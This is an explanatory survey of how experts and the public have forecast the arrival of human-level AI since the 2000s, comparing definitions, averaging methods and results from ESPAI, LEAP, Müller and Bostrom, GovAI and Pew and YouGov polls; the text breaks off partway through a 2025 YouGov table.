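# How well the public and experts have predicted human-level AI since the 2000s

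## What the surveys ask, and whom

Human-level AI broadly means a machine that can do what people can do. It has been a goal of artificial intelligence research since 1955, when John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed the field's founding workshop and conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. In 1972 the British computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 people in or near the field on how long reaching human-level AI would take. Such surveys stayed rare until the mid-2000s and then became regular. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a catalogue that the Californian research group AI Impacts maintained until early 2024, lists 20 of them. Researchers have also asked the general public much the same question.

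Surveys usually produce an estimated year for the arrival of human-level AI, such as 2047, which people in the field call a timeline. Two timelines that seem to conflict may not be comparable, because the surveyors may have described different machines or asked different kinds of people.

### What counts as human-level

Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel polled 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser name for human-level AI. They asked when a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell machine from human. They asked separately about a school exam for nine-year-olds and about research worthy of a Nobel Prize, and got a different date for each. Even the Turing test is vague, and AI Impacts notes that some people take it to mean only holding a normal conversation.

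For the 2012 and 2013 poll reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom avoided the term "human-level", which put some researchers off, and terms like "singularity", which would have tied the questionnaire to one camp. They instead coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later noticed that "most professions" was also ambiguous, since it could mean most of the job titles that exist or the jobs that most people hold. Automating a few occupations that employ many people would count far more towards the second than the first.

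The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts and colleagues ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023, set a harder target than earlier surveys. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) kept the name HLMI but defined it as the point when machines, without human help, can do "every task better and more cheaply" than people who work for a living. This definition changed "most" to "every" and "as well as" to "better", and added a condition on cost. Grace and colleagues noted that earlier surveys, with their easier targets, should give earlier dates if nothing else differed.

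Surveys that use the abbreviation "HLMI" are easy to confuse. AI Impacts counts at least three, and they define the term differently. In some it stands for "human-level machine intelligence" and in others for "high-level machine intelligence". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, at one point attaches Müller and Bostrom's wording to the ESPAI result.

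Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, wrote a moderately demanding definition of human-level AI for surveying the public, which appears in *High-level machine intelligence*. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed the same people repeatedly since 2025, has the newest definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) states its definition of AGI more exactly than the other surveys do.

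| Survey | How much the machine must do | Human yardstick | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | Pass the Turing test | A person in conversation | No condition |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions | A typical human | No condition |
| GovAI, 2018 | Almost all economically relevant tasks | The median human | No condition |
| ESPAI, 2016–2023 | Every task | Human workers | Lower than human workers' |
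| LEAP, 2026 | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A professional at the 90th percentile | At most five times that of human labour |

The last two rows show why no single scale of difficulty fits. LEAP's machine has to beat very good professionals, but it needs no hands and may cost more than the people it outperforms. ESPAI's machine has to undercut human workers at everything, and on a plain reading that includes wiring a new house, one of the tasks on ESPAI's own list. A brilliant system that lived entirely in a data centre could meet the LEAP definition and fail the ESPAI one. (Some ESPAI respondents may have overlooked the physical half; the surveyors suspect as much.)

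ESPAI also asked some respondents about the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents have consistently predicted that this would come more than sixty years after HLMI, although the two sound like the same thing.

All these definitions concern what machines could do, not what employers will actually have them do. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable system first exists, when organisations put it to wide use, and when the effects show up in jobs and productivity. American factories, for example, took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. ESPAI respondents were explicitly told to think of "feasibility, not adoption". An individual task in the survey counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could implement it within a year if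 it chose to. An economist who expects little effect on employment before 2045 and a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 may therefore both be right.

### Whether, and when

Asking when human-level AI will arrive presupposes that it will, and surveyors have handled doubters in different ways. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers offered "never" alongside four ranges of years, and 41% of those voting chose it. Müller and Bostrom put a "never" box beside each of the three dates they asked for, but their averages include only the respondents who gave a date. For the latest date, 28 of 170 respondents ticked "never". The ESPAI team coded answers such as "never" or "infinity" as 100 million years, so sceptics are counted as predicting a very late date.

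Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the ESPAI team did the same in the HLMI question. A respondent who expected a great war had to set that expectation aside, so their answer of 2050 would mean 2050 if no such disruption occurred.

In spring 2026, LEAP's organisers asked experts for the chance that AGI arrives before 2100 (strictly, that most of the panel will agree it exists by then) and the year it would arrive if it does. The median answers were 80% and 2050. Together they imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). On the same condition, the experts gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065, which implies an overall chance of 60% by then (0.8 × 0.75). If the chance climbs steadily between those years, it reaches 50% around 2057, about seven years after the median year they gave. This estimate is rough, since the two medians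 need not belong to the same people.

### From answers to a median date

A respondent's median date is the year by which they think human-level AI is as likely as not to have arrived. Müller and Bostrom collected this date from each respondent and reported the median of those years, so half the group had named an earlier year and half a later one.

They preferred the median, or middle answer, to the mean because predictions for HLMI couldn't be earlier than the present but could be as late as the year 5000, so a few very late answers could raise the mean a lot. If five people answer 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 3000, for example, the median is 2040 but the mean is 2233, which is far from every answer. In the real poll the median was 2040 and the mean was 2081, a smaller gap with the same cause.

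The ESPAI team took a longer route. Each respondent supplied three pairs, each joining a year to a probability. To each person's pairs the researchers fitted a smooth curve F(t), the chance of HLMI by year t. They used the gamma family of curves, which start at zero, rise, and level off towards 100%. They then averaged the curves at every year:

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The reported date is the year in which the pooled forecast, F̄(t), reaches 0.5. Müller and Bostrom's figure is instead the median respondent's forecast, so the two methods can give different years from the same answers. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so fitting one cannot represent a respondent who believes the event may never happen.

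Surveyors either fix the probabilities and ask for years ("by what year would you give it a 50% chance?") or fix the years and ask for probabilities ("what is the chance within 20 years?"). Grace and colleagues call the two forms logically equivalent, since both give points on the same curve of probability over time. But respondents answer them differently, so ESPAI gives each form to half its sample. Zhang and Dafoe asked the public only for probabilities, at 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

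Surveys also ask for 10% and 90% dates because a median date doesn't show how sure anyone is. Two people could both give a median of 2050, one with 10% and 90% dates of 2045 and 2055, the other with 2028 and 2200. The second sees a real chance of human-level AI within a few years, while the first sees almost none. For anyone who has to prepare, the 10% date may matter more than the median. If someone's 10% dates are well judged, nine in ten of them will pass without the predicted event happening, so a 10% date of 2022 that passed without human-level AI is little evidence about that person's judgment.

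Before 2009, surveyors mostly asked for a date with no probability attached. AI Impacts says it is unclear what those answers mean, but they may be median dates.

### Experts and the public

Nobody has a track record of predicting human-level AI, so surveyors have had to choose people with related expertise. In 2016, the ESPAI team contacted everyone who had published a paper at either of two leading machine learning conferences the year before. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), expanded to six venues and received responses from 2,778 researchers. These respondents know the technology, but Grace and colleagues describe them as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

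Müller and Bostrom surveyed four smaller groups with quite different leanings: the 100 most cited living authors in AI, mostly senior technical people; members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence; participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, many of them critical of large claims; and participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI and its impacts. AGI researchers made up the largest block of replies, which bothered Toby Walsh. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), he surveyed AI and robotics experts outside that circle, expecting them to be more cautious.

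AI Impacts gives reasons for and against surveying AGI researchers. They have the most relevant knowledge because they work on the problem itself. But people who think a project is hopeless seldom join it, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. Both effects bias their forecasts towards early dates. With some older surveys, the concern is instead that respondents knew too little about AI. William Bainbridge's 2005 respondents had contributed to reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology and other "converging" technologies, and few of them worked in AI. Bruce Klein's 888 respondents in 2007 seem to have been acquaintances of Klein, an AGI enthusiast, which would make them closer to futurists than to members of a profession.

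Staff and leaders of AI companies are a newer category. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a comparison by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says company leaders have the best view of unreleased systems but an obvious interest in talking them up. LEAP surveys more than 330 experts, a mix of industry staff, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. It also surveys 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Superforecasters usually know less about AI than AI researchers do, but they have forecasting skill that the researchers may lack.

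"The public" is an equally broad label. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Walsh's 548 non-experts were readers of a news article about AI. Müller and Bostrom, hoping to learn the popular view, put their questionnaire on a website for anyone to fill in. The last two samples were self-selected, so there is no particular reason to think they resemble the general public.

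### Why the record is hard to judge

A 2006 prediction that human-level AI was more than 50 years away cannot be confirmed before 2056. Nearly every expert median date since then has fallen in the 2030s or later, so the main prediction cannot yet be scored. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's basic weaknesses. Even if human-level AI arrived, people might not agree that it had. LEAP's organisers address this by having their own panel decide. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, uses a checklist, which 80,000 Hours considers too strict because it requires robotic skill and too lax because it ignores long, independent work.

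Researchers can score the smaller predictions that many of the same people made. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and respondents expected 20 of them within ten years. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and its organisers could score 38 of its short-term questions by mid-2025, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. A good score on such questions is some evidence of judgment about AI, but it is unclear how far that judgment extends to an event with no precedent. Müller and Bostrom said their aim was to gauge perceptions, and they never claimed to be forecasting.

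By late 2026 the outcomes of narrower predictions were quickly becoming known. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the longest software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model completes with 80% success. On 20 April 2026 the figure was 1.5 hours, and LEAP's median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. By December the leading models often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. No machine could yet do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and most of the experts' median dates for human-level AI were still more than a decade away.

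## Expert answers since 2005

Donald Michie's 1972 poll is a useful baseline. Fewer than a third of respondents expected a machine with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and the median answer was 50 years, or 2022. The polls of the 2000s were informal, and their answers varied more than those of the larger surveys that followed.

### Informal polls, 2005 to 2012

Bainbridge's 26 respondents in 2005 gave a median of 2085, the latest date for human-level AI in AI Impacts' catalogue. The late date is more surprising because Bainbridge asked only when the computing power and scientific knowledge would exist to build a machine functionally equivalent to the human brain. A question about when such a machine would be built should have drawn an even later date.

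At AI@50 a year later, the audience voted live with wireless devices. It included every living participant of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, graduate students on American defence research money, and a few theorists. The organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 23 chose a date within 50 years, 50 chose more than 50 years and 50 chose "never". On two other questions, only 19 of 89 voters thought that people would never understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, and only 15 of 110 thought that people would never understand its architecture well enough. Some of the audience apparently believed that science might learn enough to simulate thinking but that machines would never reproduce all of human intelligence.

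Klein's acquaintances, polled in 2007, gave dates between 2030 and 2050. Baum and the two Goertzels then surveyed 21 participants at the 2009 AGI conference, on paper and without anonymity. Theirs was the first survey in AI Impacts' catalogue to collect all three of the 10%, 50% and 90% dates. The median dates for passing the Turing test were 2020, 2040 and 2075, respectively. The 50% date was 2030 for passing an exam for nine-year-olds and 2045 for doing Nobel-quality research.

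Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled 35 people at the 2011 Winter Intelligence Conference, and the group's median date for human-level AI was 2050. Müller and Bostrom found this group "a bit more guarded" than the one polled at the 2009 meeting, although many of the same people attended both. Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 people in 2011 and 2012, about half of whom worked on AGI, and their median date was 2035. Kruel asked only about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, which may explain why no later expert survey has produced an earlier date.

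Instead of asking for forecasts, the economist Robin Hanson informally asked roughly ten AI experts how far their subfields had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years. Almost all those whose subfields had not already reached it said less than 10% of the way, which implies a wait of more than 200 years at the same pace. The much larger ESPAI survey of 2023 asked a similar question. Grace and colleagues projected each respondent's account of past progress forward and got a median of 19 years to human-level performance in that person's area. Hanson's longer wait probably reflects his tiny sample, or slower progress in the field at the time, more than his method.

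### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people and received 170 responses, a rate of 31%. Most people got a personal link by email, while members of the Greek association got a message on their mailing list. People who belonged to two groups got the questionnaire once, but their answers counted in both groups, so slightly fewer than 170 people responded. The response rate ranged from 10% among the Greek researchers to 65% among the AGI conference participants.

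Across all the responses, the median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The pooled 2040 owes a good deal to the AGI participants, who supplied 72 of the 170 responses and whose own median was 2040. The philosophers' conference gave 2048, and both the Greek association and the 100 most cited authors gave 2050. Müller and Bostrom accordingly summarised the result as "around 2040-2050". (AI Impacts lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the most cited authors, but these are the pooled figures; that group's own dates were 2024, 2050 and 2070.)

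Individuals differed far more than groups. The standard deviation of the 50% date was 153 years, and a few answers in distant centuries account for much of that. The most cited authors varied least on this question, but their standard deviation was still 110 years.

### The first ESPAI survey, 2016

Most earlier polls had surveyed people at a particular meeting. Grace and colleagues wanted a defined population, so they wrote to 1,634 researchers with papers at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of them (21%) responded. The invitation did not mention the survey's content. The questionnaire took about 12 minutes, and they paid respondents for completing it.

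The team developed the questions in interviews with machine learning researchers. To keep the survey short, the software gave each respondent a random selection of questions. Most got the question about HLMI, and a smaller group got the one about the full automation of labour.

The pooled forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years (2025) and a 50% chance within 45 (2061). Neither seniority nor citation count predicted a respondent's date. Walsh put a nearly identical question to AI and robotics experts soon afterwards. The AI experts' 50% date was 2061 and the robotics experts' was 2065, so the ESPAI date does not seem peculiar to machine learning researchers. It is about twenty years later than Müller and Bostrom's, but ESPAI's definition of HLMI also requires a much more capable machine.

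### Two surveys in between, 2018 and 2019

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed attendees of ICML, IJCAI (a general AI conference) and a joint conference on human-level AI in Prague in summer 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They approached people at random, collected 406 email addresses and got 164 complete responses.

The survey defined its milestones by the share of "human tasks" that AI could do, rather than by a single human-level machine. Human tasks were all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do, and an AI counted as doing one if it matched a typical human at it. Three scenarios involved narrow systems that would collectively cover 50%, 90% or 99% of these tasks, and two involved a single broadly capable system that could do 90% or 99% of them. For each scenario, respondents gave the dates by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance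 of happening.

The 50% date for narrow systems covering 90% of tasks was 2043, about 25 years away. For a single system covering 99%, the researchers' pooled estimate was 2074, about 56 years away. AI Impacts lists only the second date, which makes this look like the most pessimistic of the modern surveys, but the same people's date for 90% of tasks was close to Müller and Bostrom's.

Respondents also estimated what share of tasks AI could already do. The median estimate was 21.5% in 2018, and the median forecasts were 40% in five years and 60% in ten. These forecasts are not fully consistent with their other answers, in which the median respondent gave only an even chance that AI would be able to do 50% of tasks within ten years.

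A year later, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, a group based at GovAI, returned to NeurIPS and ICML for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They wrote to all 2,652 authors from the two 2018 meetings and received 524 responses. They dropped 214 that skipped the forecasting questions, 12 in which the probabilities fell for later dates, and 2 with unintelligible text. That left 296, of whom 289 gave usable answers on human-level AI. They were asked when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 50% date was 2060.

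The date was almost the same as in 2016, which is surprising if definitions matter much, because the GovAI target is plainly easier than ESPAI's. It allows machines to fail at a tenth of tasks and sets no condition on cost. Either researchers had become more cautious over three years or many of them did not consider the wording closely.

Zhang and colleagues also recontacted all 352 of the 2016 respondents, and 84 replied. The team could match new answers to old ones for 49 of them, the first time anyone had asked the same people an AI forecasting question twice. These respondents got the original ESPAI definition. Their pooled 50% date moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076, in about three years. With 49 people the shift was not statistically significant, but it fits the idea that researchers had grown more cautious and that the easier definition was hiding it.

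### ESPAI 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts and colleagues repeated their survey from 12 June to 3 August 2022 with almost identical questions. They split the list of 2021 NeurIPS and ICML authors with another research team, so only a random half was invited to ESPAI. Of those invited, 738 (17%) responded. The pooled forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, one year earlier than the 2016 forecast.

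The 2023 survey ran from 5 to 24 October and was far bigger. The team added three more conferences and a journal, gathered about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Messages to 1,607 people bounced, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 (15%) responded. A pilot had shown that offering $50 raised the response rate substantially, so the team offered it to everyone. The median respondent took about 16 minutes, and 95% finished, up from 73% the year before.

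The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, which is now weeks away, and a 50% chance by 2047. The wider pool of people surveyed could have caused part of the 13-year drop in the 50% date from 2060, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the whole sample.

### What exists after 2023

ESPAI's published results end with the 2023 survey. In October 2025, Grace (2025) wrote in *FAQ* that a fourth survey had taken place in 2024 and that its results were "coming soon". The AI Impacts blog had no results as of May 2026; its last ESPAI item before Grace's post was a December 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 data. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues still used 2047 as their headline figure from AI researchers. The longest-running series of expert dates therefore has no published data on how AI researchers have reacted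 to the advances of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

Other surveys of researchers are not good substitutes for ESPAI. Grace compares it with a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that was 53% larger but had a response rate of only 4%. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but that finding is about policy and does not give a date for human-level AI.

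Enthusiasts often give early dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a call for entries to an online forecasting survey, reports that the previous year's entrants gave a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. Anyone could take part, and the definition leaves out physical work, so the gap between 2030 and ESPAI's 2047 does not show that researchers have changed their minds.

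### LEAP

The best recent evidence comes from LEAP, a roughly monthly survey of a fixed panel that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Its first three waves covered general AI progress, AI in science, and the adoption and social effects of AI. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each wave and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation in total. By comparison, ESPAI surveys its respondents once, for about 15 minutes.

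LEAP's expert panel extends beyond AI researchers. In its *Wave 2* (2025), which ran from 18 August to 15 September, the 277 experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. More than half were economists or policy specialists. The same wave included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. LEAP's and ESPAI's expert medians therefore describe different populations, so a difference between them could come entirely from who was surveyed. But LEAP works well for measuring change over time within its own panel.

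The LEAP panel answered a question about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year for agreement was 2050, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that they gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047 on the same assumption.

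The AGI question asks for the probability of a majority verdict by the panel, so a panel slow to accept that AGI had arrived would push the date back. Another LEAP question, in the first wave, asked experts what share of panellists would say that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI in 2030. Their average answer was 23%, which the institute at first presented as a probability. It changed its report after a reader objected, in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel's announcement, that a share of panellists is not a chance of the event.

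### The record in one table

Brackets show how many people answered the date question, where that number is available and smaller than the total. Michie, Bainbridge, AI@50 and Klein asked for a date without a probability, so their answers are in the 50% column only for convenience.

| Year | Survey | Respondents | What the machine must do | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie | 67 | Show intelligence at adult human level | – | 2022 | – |
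| 2005 | Bainbridge | 26 | Be buildable as the functional equivalent of a human brain | – | 2085 | – |
| 2006 | AI@50 | 123 | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | – | After 2056 | – |
| 2007 | Klein | 888 | Surpass human-level intelligence | – | 2030–2050 | – |
| 2009 | Baum and colleagues | 21 | Pass the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| 2011 | Sandberg and Bostrom | 35 | Reach human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
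| 2011–12 | Kruel | 37 | Roughly match humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 | Do most professions as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| 2016 | ESPAI | 352 (259) | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2025 | 2061 | – |
| 2017 | Walsh, AI experts | 200 | Nearly the same as ESPAI | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
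| 2017 | Walsh, robotics experts | 101 | Nearly the same as ESPAI | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| 2018 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 164 | Do 99% of paid tasks with one broadly capable system | 2046 | 2074 | 2117 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 296 (289) | Do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human | 2039 | 2060 | 2119 |
| 2022 | ESPAI | 738 (461) | Same as ESPAI 2016 | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 |
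| 2023 | ESPAI | 2,778 (1,714) | Same as ESPAI 2016 | 2027 | 2047 | 2186 |
| 2026 | LEAP experts | Panel of over 330 | Do at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 25% by 2039 | 2050, if before 2100 | 75% by 2065 |

The bracketed numbers explain most of the conflicting counts in circulation. ESPAI assigned questions at random, so no question reached everyone, and the team also discarded unusable answers. AI Impacts lists 352 people for 2016, which is the total number of respondents, but its figures of 461 for 2022 and 1,714 for 2023 count only answers to the HLMI question. The 2016 survey had 259 HLMI answers, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about the prospect of conscious machines. Hardly anyone skipped the HLMI question on purpose, since in 2023 an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

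Sources also give different 50% dates for the same survey. Grace and colleagues give 2060 for ESPAI 2022 but also describe that forecast as 37 years away, which makes 2059. The survey ran in the middle of the year, so rounding probably accounts for the difference. AI Impacts also lists 2059 for the 2019 survey, while Zhang and colleagues report 2060 and note that the result varies slightly with the method of averaging. *Futures with Digital Minds* gives 2050 for ESPAI 2022, which must be an error, because the same passage describes a 13-year fall to 2047, which would be from 2060.

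Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 survey's data with their preferred averaging method and got a forecast of 2058 instead of 2061. AI Impacts lists the survey under 2015, the year of the conferences from which the team took the names of people to survey.

The 90% column needs the most caution. Müller and Bostrom's 2075 is the median of individual answers. ESPAI's 2186 is the year in which the average of all respondents' probability curves reaches 90%. If slightly more than a tenth of respondents put HLMI many centuries away, that average stays below 90% for centuries. The gap between the two figures is therefore weak evidence about whether experts became less certain.

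### Midcentury dates and wide disagreement

Every 50% date in the table, given between 2009 and 2026, falls between 2035 and 2074, and most fall between 2040 and 2061. Müller and Bostrom mentioned an old suspicion that predictions of AI cluster "in 25 years or so" no matter when people are asked. The table only partly supports this. The wait implied by the median date was 31 years in 2009, about 27 in 2012–13, 45 in 2016, 56 in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' hardest scenario, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The LEAP experts' date of 2050 was also 24 years away when they gave it. The targets changed over the same period, so the table alone cannot show how much opinion changed. Only the three ESPAI surveys kept the same definition, and their dates were 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

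The experts disagree widely, which the medians don't show. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' median respondent gave an even chance that a single system would be able to do 99% of tasks within 50 years, but the mean answer was 106 years, and 15 of the 164 respondents gave an answer that the researchers read as "never" for at least one scenario. ESPAI's 2023 forecast has a narrower uncertainty band than the 2022 one. Grace and colleagues explain that the band measures how precisely they know the average view, and that it narrowed because they had many more respondents, not because individual forecasts had converged.

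LEAP's experts disagreed just as widely on a much narrower question, whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. In late summer 2025, a quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter put it at 30% or less, according to Sarma and colleagues.

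## Public answers since the 2000s

Pollsters rarely ask the general public for the dates by which human-level AI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, as expert surveys do. They usually ask whether a statement about machines will come true, by a given year or ever. The answers can look contradictory. In 2023 the median American adult expected human-level AI in five years, yet in 2025 six in ten Americans thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence.

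### Telephone polls in 2010 and 2014

For *Life in 2050* (2010), an early national poll run with *Smithsonian* magazine, Pew Research Center interviewed 1,546 American adults by telephone in April 2010. Interviewers asked whether possible developments would definitely happen by 2050, probably happen, probably not happen or definitely not happen. Half the sample, 779 people, were asked about computers able to "carry on a conversation just like a human being", and 81% expected them by 2050 (28% "definitely" and 53% "probably"). This was the highest share for any scientific or technological advance on Pew's list, followed by a cure for cancer at 71%.

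Someone who put the odds at 55% would count towards the 81% in the same way as someone who was certain.

Pew described the result as a prediction that computers would pass the Turing test, although the interviewers did not mention a judge or a test. The specialists at the 2009 AGI conference gave computers a 50% chance of passing that test by 2040, so they also thought it probable by 2050, and the public was not obviously more optimistic than they were. The public's favourite technological prediction had largely come true by October 2025, about 25 years before its deadline, when a YouGov (2025) survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo found that 58% had used an AI chatbot.

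Opinion was more divided about creative work. In February 2014, Pew Research Center asked 1,001 adults whether computers would match people at making art, such as music, novels or paintings, within 50 years (*U.S. Views of Technology and the Future*, 2014). Of all respondents, 51% thought so and 45% did not, while 59% of college graduates thought it would not happen. But 85% of people who had attended college expected laboratories to grow custom organs for transplant, compared with 81% of all adults, so more educated people were not generally sceptical of new technology.

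In 2014, nearly half the public doubted that computers would match human artists even by 2064. Eleven years later, 56% of the adults in the Yahoo poll said they had come across something made by AI that they first thought was real, though this is an easier standard than producing important works of art.

### The GovAI survey of 2018

Zhang and Dafoe's survey for GovAI is the most useful public poll for comparison with experts, because it asked its 2,000 respondents for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years. The survey defined HLMI as existing when machines can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human", including answering subtle common-sense questions of the kind travel agents get. It asked respondents to ignore work that law or custom reserves for people, such as jury service.

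| By | Lower quartile | Median | Mean | Upper quartile | Median among those with a computing or engineering degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 54% | 54% | 70% | 50% |
| 2038 | 50% | 70% | 70% | 88% | 70% |
| 2068 | 70% | 88% | 80% | 97% | 73% |

The median respondent thought HLMI was slightly more likely than not to arrive by 2028, and three-quarters of respondents gave it at least an even chance by 2038. The 195 respondents with a computing or engineering degree were a little more cautious, mainly about the long run. A quarter of them gave HLMI a 50% chance or less of arriving by 2068.

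Nearly all the quartiles are 30, 50, 70, 88 or 97, which suggests that people chose from a few broad ranges and the researchers recorded each range as a single figure. If so, the 54% shows that opinion centred on "about as likely as not", and its last digit means little. People who have no idea can also choose an answer in the middle of the scale.

When Zhang and Dafoe pooled the answers with the method ESPAI used for its 2016 survey, the public's 50% date was 2026, compared with 2061 for the machine learning researchers. They did not think ESPAI's harder target could explain the 35-year gap, because the gap seemed too large and an earlier pilot had given similar results.

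The pilot doesn't settle the matter. Zhang and Dafoe ran it in July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and described it as using ESPAI's definition. But the wording they quote concerns systems with "the intelligence of an average human being", which is a much easier target than ESPAI's. The median estimates of the chance of reaching it were 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. These are lower than the 2018 figures, even though the machine described was, if anything, less capable than the one in the 2018 survey.

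The 2019 survey of researchers by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence because it asked about a milestone much closer to the one the public was asked about. The researchers still predicted it for 2060, 34 years later than the public did, so most of the gap seems to be a real difference of opinion.

The researchers were asked to compare machines with people paid to do each task, while the public was asked to compare them with the median human. Most people cannot fill a tooth, so a machine could beat the median human at dentistry and still be worse than any dentist. Taken literally, the public's question set a low bar for skilled work. By late 2026 the leading models were well ahead of the median human at programming and advanced mathematics. But no machine could do almost all paid work, because much of it is physical, and the public's pooled date of 2026 was about to pass without HLMI.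 This is only slight evidence against the forecast, which gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by then.

Walsh's self-selected non-experts also gave an earlier date than his AI experts, 2039 against 2061.

### The AIMS surveys of 2021 and 2023

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, surveys Americans about the moral and social standing of AI. For its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the institute questioned 1,232 adults in November and December 2021 and a new sample of 1,169 between April and June 2023. It questioned another 1,099 people for a supplementary survey in June and July 2023. It designed all three samples to represent US adults, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

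The 2023 respondents gave the earliest dates of any national poll. Their median estimate was two years to AGI (2025) and five years to both human-level AI and superintelligence (2028). Superintelligence is usually understood as AI far beyond human ability. The median for sentient AI, meaning AI able to have experiences such as pain, was also five years, and respondents expected it significantly sooner than those in 2021 had.

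The institute left the terms undefined because it wanted to record how people understood them. Respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI, perhaps because they took "general" to mean able to talk about anything, which ChatGPT could already do. A fifth also thought that some AIs were already sentient, which most researchers denied.

The institute compared these answers with forecasts on the website Metaculus. In December 2023, Metaculus users expected AGI in August 2032 and a weaker version in October 2026. The public's estimate of two years is much closer to the forecast for the weaker version, which fits the idea that many respondents were picturing something like a very good chatbot. Nobody can score the prediction of AGI by 2025, because the respondents never had to say what would count as AGI.

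### YouGov's polls of 2025 and 2026

In the October 2025 Yahoo poll, YouGov asked each respondent to rate separately how likely five predictions were to come true "at some point in the future".

| Statement | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 36% |
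| AI will become advanced enough to help solve problems like curing cancer | 15% | 45% | 40% |
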